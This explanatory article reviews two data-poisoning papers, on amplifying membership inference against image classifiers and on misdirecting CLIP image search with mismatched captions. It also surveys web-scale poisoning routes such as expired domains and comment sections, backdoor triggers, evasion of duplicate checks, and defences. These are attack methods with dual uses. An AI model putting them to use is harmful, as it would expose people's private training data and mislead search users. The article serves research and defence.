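# Yang Zhang's data poisoning research: exposing training data and misdirecting image-text models

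## What is data poisoning, and what did the two papers ask?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Yang Zhang, a security researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, is the last author of two papers on the subject. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Shen and colleagues planted samples that made it easier to tell whose data a classifier had learned from. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2023), Ziqing Yang, Xinlei He and colleagues used mismatched captions to make an image search model return the wrong kind of picture.

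### How outsiders reach the training data

Developers collect much of their training data automatically from the web, where anyone can publish, and in quantities that nobody can check by hand. For years, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get samples into a dataset, and studied the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. One of their targets was LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Its publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of those addresses are on domains that have expired. Whoever buys such a domain can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new picture with the old caption. The team could have controlled 0.01% of the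 collection, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted a check that detects swapped files.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether attackers could poison text datasets through website comment sections. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many language-model datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated posting comments, then ran the altered pages through the usual text extraction and quality filters. They estimate that a planted comment would survive into the final training set on about 0.13% of pages (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). That share is small, but it is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3,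 the open dataset they used for comparison.

All of this shows that poisoning is feasible, but not that it is common. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists documented cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but these involved systems that kept learning from whatever users sent them, so an attacker could add to the training data directly. The systems were Gmail's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under a day in 2016.

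Poisoners have traditionally had one of three aims. The crudest is to lower a model's overall accuracy. An early attack on spam filters used junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence, which made the filters reject ordinary correspondence too. A more careful attacker tries to cause one chosen error, such as making a scanner pass a particular piece of malware as harmless, without affecting the model's other results. The third aim is to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In a well-known 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the resulting classifier assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen category.

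### Dirty labels and clean labels

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and only some poisoning attacks tamper with the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, such as a photograph of an aeroplane labelled "cat". Anyone who looks at it will see the mistake. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical against most classifiers, because developers tend to scrape unlabelled pictures, have people label them, and then screen out the oddities.

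In clean-label poisoning, the label looks right to a human. For example, an attacker takes a photograph of a frog labelled "frog" and shifts its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Chen and colleagues let each colour value move by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker chooses the shifts so that the model's encoder (also called a feature extractor), which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, gives the frog an embedding close to that of an aeroplane. A person checking the data sees a correctly labelled frog, but the part of the model that assigns categories receives something much like an aeroplane under the label "frog". The attacker has to know which encoder the victim uses. Chen and colleagues assume that this is often possible, since many developers build on public encoders.

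The objection to dirty labels is much weaker when a model learns from pictures and their captions collected from the web. The person who posts a picture usually writes its caption too, and nobody labels the picture afterwards, so a false caption can go straight into the training data.

### Membership inference

The privacy attack in the first paper is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, and an insurer that already holds one person's medical file wants to know whether that person was one of them. The insurer runs the file through the model and studies the output. If the output reveals that the file was in the training data, the insurer learns that this person has the disease, even though the attack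 exposes nothing else about them.

The leak arises because training repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the training records. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 for a patient in its training data and 0.80 for a similar patient who wasn't, the losses are about 0.03 and 0.22. An attacker who knows the correct answer and can see the model's probabilities can compute both losses. The simplest form of membership inference labels a record as part of the training data if its loss is below a chosen cut-off. The gap in loss between training records and other records tends to widen when a model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of individual training records along with the general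 pattern.

In practice, the two groups' losses overlap, because some members are hard examples with a high loss and some non-members are easy examples with a low loss. Any cut-off will therefore misclassify some examples, and these mistakes can be counted in different ways.

### Two ways to score the attack

An attack might score 100 members and 100 non-members, giving higher scores to records that look more like members. The first measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The second measure, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), is the share of members that score above a cut-off set just low enough for one of the 100 non-members to score above it too. Guessing gives 1%.

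An attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members is good only at ruling people out. It scores 40 of the non-members below everyone else and scatters the other 60 evenly among the members. There are 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member. The member scores higher in all 4,000 pairs that include one of those 40 non-members, and in half of the other 6,000, so the AUC is 7,000 / 10,000 = 0.70. But at the cut-off that lets one non-member through, the attack catches about two members, which is hardly better than guessing.

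Another attack might rank ten members above everybody else and do no better than guessing on the other 90. Its members would rank higher in 1,000 + 4,500 = 5,500 pairs, for an AUC of 0.55, making it much the weaker attack by that measure. But at the same cut-off it would catch about 11 members, ten of whom rank above every non-member. Those ten people would have lost their privacy, which the AUC doesn't show because it averages them with 90 who have lost nothing.

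Real attacks behave this way too. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the simple low-loss attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. It was right about membership 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it rated least likely to be members, it was right every time. The team therefore recommended judging attacks by their true-positive rate (TPR) at very low false-positive rates (FPR), such as 0.1% or less. Chen and colleagues accept this argument and report TPR at 1% FPR alongside AUC, although 1% is a looser limit than Carlini's team recommended.

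Even a good TPR can make an attack look more effective than it is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the measure doesn't account for how rare members usually are. Suppose there are 100 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attack reaches a TPR of 5% at 1% FPR. It flags five members and 100 non-members, so fewer than one in twenty of the people it flags are members. This matters for interpreting the first paper's results because its experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members.

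### How CLIP connects pictures and words

The second paper concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. The model learns from batches of pictures with their captions. A batch of 128 pairs has 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible combinations of a picture and a caption, of which only 128 are true matches. Training pushes the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and those of the 16,256 mismatched combinations apart. After enough batches, a photograph of a sheep and the words "a sheep in a field" have similar embeddings, even if that photograph and that sentence never appeared in the data.

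Image search takes little extra work. The search engine computes an embedding for every picture in its collection. When a user types a query, the text encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the engine returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Training relies only on the captions to determine which text belongs with which image. If an attacker plants pictures of aeroplanes with captions about sheep, training treats the pairs as true matches, and the model learns to associate the two. Ziqing Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could post such pairs on social media and wait for a developer to collect them. An attacker could also buy lapsed domains. The buyer cannot edit the captions in the published list, but can look for addresses that the list already pairs with captions about sheep and put pictures of aeroplanes there.

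### The two questions and the people who asked them

Chen and colleagues asked whether poisoning can damage the privacy of other people's data, and found that it can, at least for image classifiers. Their attacker wants to make it easier to tell which records of one chosen category were in the training set, while the model goes on working about as well as before. The three classic aims, by contrast, all concern what a model gets wrong. The people at risk are those who supplied honest data, which the attacker never sees. The paper acknowledges two other teams that were using poisoning to cause privacy leaks at about the same time.

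Ziqing Yang and colleagues asked whether an attacker can poison the text side of an image-text model as well as the image side, and which side is more vulnerable. The one earlier study they knew of, by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, targeted the image encoder to spoil later image classification. Searching for images with a text description also depends on the text encoder. Yang's team gives the example of a user who types in a description of a child playing with a dog and gets violent or racist pictures. They found that an attacker can poison both sides.

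Zhang wrote both papers with other researchers. Yufei Chen, of Xi'an Jiaotong University and City University of Hong Kong, led the first. The co-authors were Chao Shen of Xi'an Jiaotong, Yun Shen of the data-storage company NetApp, Cong Wang of City University of Hong Kong, and Zhang. It appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's largest conferences. Zhang, Chao Shen and Cong Wang were the corresponding authors. According to Chen's CV, Chao Shen and Cong Wang were also Chen's doctoral supervisors.

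The second paper came mostly from CISPA, Zhang's institution. Ziqing Yang, then a doctoral student there, led the work, and Yang's web page lists Michael Backes and Zhang as joint advisers. Backes is also a co-author, along with Xinlei He and Zheng Li of CISPA, Mathias Humbert of the University of Lausanne and Pascal Berrang of the University of Birmingham. They presented the paper in July 2023 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Zhang, whom CISPA lists as tenured faculty, is the last author on both papers, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised or guided the work.

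## How can planted samples reveal whose data a model was trained on?

Overfitting makes it easier to tell which samples a model was trained on, so an attacker who can make a model overfit to one category can expose the people whose data is in that category. Chen and colleagues do this by planting images that contradict the genuine ones.

### Planting a contradiction

Suppose an attacker wants to find out which aeroplane pictures are in a classifier's training set. In the dirty-label attack, the attacker gathers other aeroplane pictures, gives each a random wrong label such as "cat" or "ship", and gets them into the training data. The training set then contains hundreds of similar pictures, some labelled "aeroplane" and some labelled as something else. Shared features such as wings and sky no longer predict the label, so the model can reduce its loss only by picking up on details of individual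 pictures. It ends up memorising the correctly labelled aeroplanes one by one, which widens the gap between how it responds to members and non-members of the training set.

In an appendix to the paper, Chen and colleagues measure this crowding using distances between embeddings. For each training image, they take the distance to the nearest image with a different label, subtract the distance to the nearest image with the same label, and divide by the smaller of the two. If an aeroplane image is 4 units from the nearest other aeroplane and 5 units from the nearest picture of anything else, the result is (5 − 4) / 4 = 0.25. Planting an aeroplane labelled "cat" 3 units away changes it to (3 − 4) / 3 = −0.33. Lower values tend to go with more leakage.

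The clean-label attack creates the same contradiction inside the encoder. Let *x* be a picture of a frog labelled "frog", *b* a picture of an aeroplane, and *g* the encoder. The attacker looks for an altered frog picture *x*′ that

minimises ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*b*)‖₂, subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

The first expression is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The second is the largest change to any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker starts from the original frog image and makes 1,000 small adjustments to bring its embedding closer to the aeroplane's. The match is only approximate, which may be why this attack exposes less than the dirty-label one.

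The attacker needs pictures that closely resemble the victim's and a way to get some of them into the training set. Only the clean-label attack also requires knowing the encoder. To test a particular picture afterwards, the attacker also needs that picture, its correct label, and the probability the model gives each category.

### Scoring a picture

The attacker turns those probabilities into a single membership score. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, describe the score as a modified form of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If *p* is the probability of the correct label and the *q*ᵢ are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the score is

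*M* = −(1 − *p*) log *p* − Σ *q*ᵢ log(1 − *q*ᵢ).

The first term grows as the model becomes less sure of the right answer, and the second grows as it becomes surer of a wrong one. With only two categories, the terms are equal and the formula shortens to −2(1 − *p*) log *p*. Using natural logarithms, a picture that the model classifies correctly with confidence 0.9 scores 0.021, and one at confidence 0.6 scores 0.409. Low scores therefore mark likely members, and the attack flags every picture that scores below a cut-off. The preprint of Chen and colleagues' paper mistakenly states that members tend to score higher, but the conference version is correct.

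### How much more the models leaked

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (animals and vehicles), CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted by attractiveness) and PatchCamelyon (tissue samples, some containing cancer). They split each dataset into members, non-members and pictures for the attacker, with 10,000 pictures in each set (4,000 for STL-10). They built classifiers on five public encoders, training only two new layers on top of each encoder. They then attacked each category in turn and averaged the results.

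These are the figures for one encoder, ResNet50, on two of the datasets:

| Dataset and attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0.597 | 1.06% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, dirty-label | 0.930 | 7.38% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 0.861 | 1.73% | 83.8% |
| PatchCamelyon, no poison | 0.543 | 1.35% | 89.1% |
| PatchCamelyon, dirty-label | 0.701 | 2.25% | 82.0% |
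| PatchCamelyon, clean-label | 0.611 | 1.47% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC rises sharply under both attacks, while accuracy falls only slightly. The number of members an attacker could identify with confidence rises much less. Each CIFAR-10 category has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. With a cut-off that wrongly flags ten non-members, the attacker correctly flags about 11 members of the target category without poison, 74 with dirty-label poison and 17 with clean-label poison. If there were ten non-members for every member, which is more realistic, the same cut-off would produce 100 false alarms.

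The poison makes up a larger share of the target category than of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, the attacker adds 1,000 pictures of the target category to 10,000 honest pictures of all categories, which the paper calls a 10% budget. The attacker spreads the planted pictures evenly over the ten labels to avoid suspicion, so 100 are labelled correctly and 900 are mislabelled. The honest data has only 1,000 pictures of each category, so if the target is aeroplanes, 900 of the 2,000 aeroplanes in the training set have the wrong label. Even with 100 planted pictures, or 1% of the number of honest ones, the dirty-label attack raised ResNet50's average AUC from 0.597 to 0.708.

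On PatchCamelyon, the attack exposes less about the training data and reduces accuracy more. The paper sets the number of planted pictures by dividing the number of honest pictures by the number of categories. PatchCamelyon has only two categories, so the attacker adds 5,000 pictures to 10,000, making a third of the final training set planted. That hardly fits the paper's assumption that planted samples are far fewer than honest ones, and a developer might also notice the drop of seven percentage points in accuracy. The mislabelled pictures are still less concentrated than on CIFAR-10, with about 2,500 of them alongside 5,000 members of the target category, which may be one reason the leak is smaller.

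### Where the attacks fail

For the attack to work well, the planted pictures have to resemble the victim's data very closely. Chen and colleagues tried poisoning CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 mislabelled aeroplanes from STL-10. With the InceptionV3 encoder, this raised the AUC for aeroplanes by 0.066, whereas poison drawn from CIFAR-10 itself had raised it by 0.234, from 0.692 to 0.926. With the other encoders the gain was between 0.019 and 0.058. When they repeated the test with cats, two of the five encoders leaked slightly less than before. An attacker who knows only that a company trains on pictures of aeroplanes would therefore gain little from this method.

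The clean-label attack, which the team considers practical, is also weak when developers fine-tune the encoder on their own data, as many do. In the team's tests on fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models, clean-label poison had almost no effect. With ResNet50, the AUC went from 0.584 to 0.592. The tiny pixel changes work only against the encoder for which the attacker designed them. As fine-tuning adjusts the encoder, its representations of the altered frog images move back towards those of other frogs. The dirty-label attack, which the team considers impractical, became stronger, with an AUC of 0.942 and a TPR of 13.4% at 1% FPR.

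### The test with a stronger attack

The score above is a fairly weak way to detect members because it does not account for some pictures being easier to classify than others. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also used a stronger method developed by Carlini, Chien and colleagues. The attacker trains many imitations of the victim's model, called shadow models, each on a random half of the available pictures. About half the shadow models have therefore trained on any given picture. The attacker compares their losses on that picture with those of the other shadow models, then checks which group the victim model's loss resembles more.

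With 128 shadow models per encoder, dirty-label poison raised ResNet50's AUC from 0.583 to 0.694, a much smaller rise than before. The TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.56% to 0.35%. This rate stayed below the 1% that guessing would achieve for all five encoders, with or without poison. According to the appendix, the attacks increased the risk of exposure, but that is true only of the average risk that AUC measures.

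The stronger method should do best in this range, so it is strange that it does worse than guessing. One possible cause is that the attacker's shadow models weren't trained on the planted pictures and so imitated the poisoned model poorly. The appendix mentions only members and non-members in their training data. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't make the poisoned models safe, since an attacker could use the weaker score and identify 7% of members. But the claim about worst-case privacy now rests on that score alone, and for the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 the evidence is a TPR of only 1.4% to 2.7%.

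### Exposing one person at a time

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, worked on the same idea at about the same time and got far better results at low false-positive rates. Their attacker has a copy of a particular record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data. To do this, the attacker plants several copies of the record, all with the same wrong label. The team tested the attack on 250 random CIFAR-10 pictures, using models trained from scratch and the shadow-model method, with the poison included in the shadow models' training. Planting eight copies of a picture, which make up 0.03% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

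One example, a picture of a ship, shows why this works. Without poisoning, the models gave "ship" a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the picture, so an attacker couldn't tell which ones had. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, models trained without the correctly labelled picture gave "ship" at most 2.4%, while models trained with it gave between 0.4% and 28.5%. Any figure above 2.4% therefore shows that the picture was in the training data. The attack does the most harm to people who were previously safe. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four such copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

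The planted copies must all have the same wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues gave four copies four different wrong labels, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. This may help explain Chen and colleagues' modest results in that range, because their attacker assigns wrong labels at random. The comparison is imperfect, since they target a whole category and don't plant copies of the members. Tramèr and colleagues also tried to expose everyone at once, which proved much harder. When the attacker controlled half the training data and mislabelled all of it as a single category, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose only from 9% to 16%.

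Later researchers have extended the targeted attack and found weaknesses in it. *Chameleon* (2023) adapts it to models that reveal only their predicted label, without probabilities. *TabPATE* (2026) applies it to models that learn from labelled examples supplied with each query. Putting 20 mislabelled copies among those examples raised the average AUC from 0.73 to 0.96. However, *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) notes that a user who runs an ordinary membership test with the training data would see the unusually high leakage. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that correctly labelled near-copies of a record can cancel the effect. Eight mislabelled copies increased the attack's advantage by 0.24, but adding the near-copies brought it to 0.34 below its level without poison. Other researchers have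 poisoned pretrained models so that they leak the data used to fine-tune them (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024), or used poison to make membership tests give wrong answers (*What Really is a Member?*, 2025).

### Three defences

Chen and colleagues left methods for finding and removing the planted pictures to future work. They tested three ways of limiting what a model memorises, all on CIFAR-10. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, which discourages the model from fitting individual pictures. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out pictures has not improved for three rounds. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits how far any one picture can change the model and adds random noise to each change.

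Averaging the paper's figures over the five encoders gives the following results for the dirty-label attack:

| Defence | AUC, poisoned | TPR at 1% FPR, poisoned | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 5.1% | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| Early stopping | 0.577 | 1.2% | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| L2 regularisation | 0.521 | 1.2% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| DP-SGD | 0.534 | 1.2% | 69.0% | 66.6% |

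All three defences remove most of the leak. The authors prefer regularisation because they say it best balances privacy and accuracy. It clearly beats DP-SGD, with a lower AUC and higher accuracy, but its advantage over early stopping is less clear. On poisoned data, early stopping gave more accurate models for four of the five encoders, and the two defences did equally well on TPR. Regularisation did better on AUC, and on accuracy with clean data.

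That last advantage depends on some odd figures. With early stopping, ResNet50 was 77.1% accurate when trained on clean data and 84.9% accurate when trained on data that included 900 mislabelled pictures. Bad labels shouldn't raise accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Until someone repeats those runs, it's unclear whether to choose regularisation or early stopping.

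The experiments also leave out an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, although Song and Mittal had already argued that tests of privacy defences should include one. They re-examined a defence whose designers had reported that it cut the accuracy of membership inference to 51.6% on a classifier of shopping records, where guessing gives 50%. Their better attacks reached 59.5%, and stopping the training early gave about the same protection as the defence. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that capping the loss on each training example weakened their targeted attack, but a moderate cap did nothing against the version that targets everyone.

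### What differential privacy guarantees

DP-SGD is the only one of the three defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. One possible outcome is that an attacker flags the record as a member. If the record was absent, the probability of this is the false-positive rate, and if it was present, the probability is the true-positive rate. Hence, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out,

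TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

The limit applies to every record and every method of membership inference, regardless of what else is in the training data, including poison. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Chen and colleagues report an ε of 3.10 and a δ of one in a million for their poisoned models. Since *e*^3.10 is about 22.2, an attacker who accepts a 1% FPR can identify at most about 22% of members. Chen and colleagues measured a TPR of 1.04% with ResNet50 under dirty-label poison. An adaptive attacker might do better, but could not exceed about 22% if the guarantee is sound.

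The guarantee depends on how training selects its batches of pictures. The usual calculation assumes that each picture has an independent chance of entering each batch. Programmers often shuffle the dataset and work through it in order instead, but still report the ε from that calculation. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that this can overstate the privacy guarantee by up to four times, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also found substantial gaps. Chen and colleagues don't specify which method they used. The difference could matter greatly because the limit on TPR grows exponentially with ε. If the true value were 4.6 instead of 3.10, the formula would allow a TPR of about 99% at 1% FPR, which is almost no protection.

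## How can mismatched captions misdirect an image search model?

A few false captions can make a model like CLIP misclassify a chosen picture, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) first showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They planted a picture in the training data with captions about a wrong category, such as "basketball", and trained models from scratch on 3 million captioned pictures. With only three planted picture-caption pairs, the models put the picture in the chosen category, out of 1,000 possible ones, 40% of the time.

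They also used a small checkerboard patch as a hidden trigger. After training on 300 patched pictures, or 0.01% of the data, models put new patched pictures into the attacker's category about half the time. The trigger worked about as well in a dataset of 3 million pictures as in one of 50,000, with the same 300 patched pictures in each. With only 75 patched pictures, the trigger weakened once the dataset passed a million pictures.

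Carlini and Terzis mention that they also successfully attacked the text encoder, but they give results only for the image encoder. Ziqing Yang and colleagues tested both and aimed for a broader effect. Their attacker wants any ordinary description of a sheep to bring up aeroplane pictures, including ones that were never in the training data, without the user having to type a special trigger word.

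### What a false pair does during training

CLIP's training objective, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is to work out which caption in a batch belongs to which picture. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture *i* and caption *j*. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two embeddings point in similar directions. The loss for picture *i* is

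−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the picture's own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects that probability. The full loss, as given in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), averages this term with a corresponding one for choosing the right picture for each caption. Ziqing Yang and colleagues print a simpler formula, which adds the similarities of the wrong combinations and subtracts those of the true pairs, but their text describes the full version.

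Suppose a batch has three pairs, and an attacker planted the last one. These are made-up similarities at the start of training:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a train at a station" | "a sheep in a field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Train picture | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Aeroplane picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With τ = 0.1, the model gives the dog picture's own caption a probability of 79%, for a loss of 0.24. It gives the aeroplane picture's mismatched caption, about sheep, only 21%, for a loss of 1.55. Training pulls a picture and its caption together with a force proportional to one minus this probability, so it pulls the false pair together almost four times as hard as the dog pair. It also pushes the aeroplane picture away from the caption about a train, although that caption fits it better. If the similarity between the aeroplane picture and the sheep caption rises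 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the loss on the aeroplane picture falls to 0.17.

Training can raise that similarity by moving the picture's embedding, the caption's, or both. Carlini and Terzis wanted the picture's embedding to move, so they gave one picture many different captions, since moving one embedding is easier than moving many. If the attacker instead pairs many sheep captions with many aeroplane pictures, moving a single embedding is not enough. The simplest change may then be to bring sheep captions in general closer to aeroplane pictures in general, which would explain why the attack also works on new captions and pictures.

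### Three attacks on image search

Ziqing Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of pairs to the training data but doesn't know the model's design and has no control over training. They define three attacks:

- **One target image.** The attacker pairs a single picture, such as one particular aeroplane, with many captions about sheep. The attack succeeds if new sheep captions bring up that picture.
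- **One target class.** The attacker pairs sheep captions with various aeroplane pictures. The attack succeeds if new sheep captions bring up aeroplane pictures from outside the training data.
- **Several class pairs at once.** The attacker plants two or more such swaps together, for example sheep to aeroplanes and sofas to birds.

Developers often remove duplicate pictures from web data, but Carlini and Terzis note that adding a little random noise to each copy of a planted picture is enough to get past a check for exact duplicates.

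The team fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on one of two datasets. The first, Flickr-PASCAL, combines about 159,000 unlabelled picture-caption pairs from the photo site Flickr with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 pictures in 20 categories with five captions per picture. The other half, with 25 pictures per category, served as the test collection. The second dataset, COCO, has about 617,000 pairs, and its test collection has 3,900 pictures in 78 categories.

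Two measures show how well the attacks worked. Hit@K is the share of captions for which a target picture appears among the first K results. MinRank is the position of the first target picture, averaged over the captions. In this table, the figure before each arrow is the baseline from a model that the team fine-tuned on clean data:

| Attack | Dataset and swap | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
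| One image | Flickr-PASCAL, sheep to aeroplane | 0.000 → 0.320 | 0.032 → 0.968 | 79.2 → 2.2 |
| One image | COCO, boat to dog | 0.000 → 0.016 | 0.036 → 0.784 | 153.9 → 12.7 |
| One class | Flickr-PASCAL, sheep to aeroplane | 0.024 → 0.280 | 0.200 → 0.936 | 51.0 → 2.2 |
| One class | COCO, boat to dog | 0.024 → 0.012 | 0.116 → 0.516 | 123.1 → 15.3 |
| Two swaps | Flickr-PASCAL, sheep to aeroplane | 0.048 → 0.352 | 0.216 → 0.976 | 46.6 → 2.2 |
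| Two swaps | Flickr-PASCAL, sofa to bird | 0.048 → 0.008 | 0.208 → 0.552 | 33.9 → 12.8 |
| Two swaps | COCO, boat to dog | 0.020 → 0.016 | 0.120 → 0.604 | 125.4 → 13.9 |
| Two swaps | COCO, zebra to train | 0.012 → 0.012 | 0.032 → 0.516 | 288.5 → 12.8 |

The one-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL used 125 planted pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.08%. After the poisoning, 117 of the 125 sheep captions in the test returned an aeroplane in the first ten results, and 35 returned one in first place.

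The same attack looks weaker on COCO, where it used 1,420 pairs (0.24%). About half of the boat captions brought up a dog in the first ten results, but only three of 250 had one in first place. Part of the difference comes from the size of the test collections, since position 15 out of 3,900 pictures and position 2.2 out of 500 are both in about the top 0.4%. Even so, someone who looks only at the first result would rarely notice the COCO attack.

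The baseline makes the attacks look slightly less effective than they were, because the team measured it with captions chosen at random from the whole test set. On Flickr-PASCAL, about one in twenty of those captions describes an aeroplane and should retrieve an aeroplane image. When the team gave the sheep captions to the original pretrained CLIP, Hit@10 for aeroplanes was 0.032, compared with the baseline's 0.200.

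Ordinary searches worked about as well as before. On Flickr-PASCAL, the share of captions whose own picture appeared in the first ten results went from 0.971 to 0.968 under the one-class attack. On COCO it rose from 0.836 to 0.866. False captions are unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a few percentage points may be variation between training runs. The team computed these figures within batches of pictures, which is an easier test than searching the whole collection. The figures are also averages over all categories, so they could hide damage to searches for sheep, and the paper doesn't report how often sheep captions still returned pictures of sheep.

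### How small is 0.08%?

The overall poisoning rate is low mainly because most of the dataset has nothing to do with sheep, so it understates how much of the sheep data the attacker poisoned. The labelled half of PASCAL used for training has 25 sheep pictures with five captions each, or 125 pairs, and the attacker planted another 125. At least half of the captions from PASCAL's sheep category were therefore paired with a picture of an aeroplane. The Flickr pictures have no labels and probably include some sheep, and CLIP had already learned about sheep before fine-tuning, so the poisoned share of all the sheep data it saw is uncertain. An attacker who wanted to misdirect searches for something more common, such as dogs, might need many more pairs.

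The attack still had an effect at a poisoning rate of only 0.03%, or about 50 pairs, with the first aeroplane appearing at position 6 on average. It worked after one or two epochs, and using either of two other CLIP image encoders made little difference. When the team cut COCO to a half or a quarter of its size and kept the poisoning rate at 0.24%, the results showed no clear trend. The number of planted pairs shrank along with the dataset, so this test does not establish whether a fixed number of pairs would still work in a much larger dataset.

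### Other datasets and harder targets

The attack on image search carries over between datasets much better than Chen and colleagues' attack on privacy, which worked poorly when the planted pictures came from a different dataset. Ziqing Yang and colleagues poisoned a model's training on Visual Genome, another collection of captioned pictures, and tested it on PASCAL. They searched the captions for "sheep", "lamb" and "goat" to find sheep captions, and for "plane" and "jet" to find aeroplane pictures. The first aeroplane then appeared at position 2.0 on average, and Hit@10 was 0.960, slightly better than when the poison was in Flickr-PASCAL. The paper doesn't give the number of planted pairs for this test, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attacker evidently needs only pictures and captions about the right subjects, and the pictures don't have to come from the victim's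 own dataset.

The team also tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL categories. In most cases the first target picture appeared at around position 10, so the swap from sheep to aeroplanes, at 2.2, is one of the more successful examples. The attack did worst when the target category was "person". Many pictures in other categories also show people, such as one in the "chair" category with a caption about two girls in pink and blue outfits. The team attributes the poor result to these correctly matched pairs diluting the poison. The scoring may also play a part. If a poisoned model returns a picture of people sitting on chairs for a sheep caption, the attack has arguably worked, but the test counts that picture as a chair.

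Jingfeng Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *MP-Nav* that existing attacks pick their pairs of concepts at random and can fail when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones. They made such attacks much more effective by choosing concepts with similar meanings and selecting which examples to poison.

### Which encoder is more vulnerable?

Ziqing Yang and colleagues give conflicting answers to this question. They measured how far the embeddings of the test pictures and captions differed between a model fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on poisoned data. They used cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity, so identical embeddings have a distance of 0.

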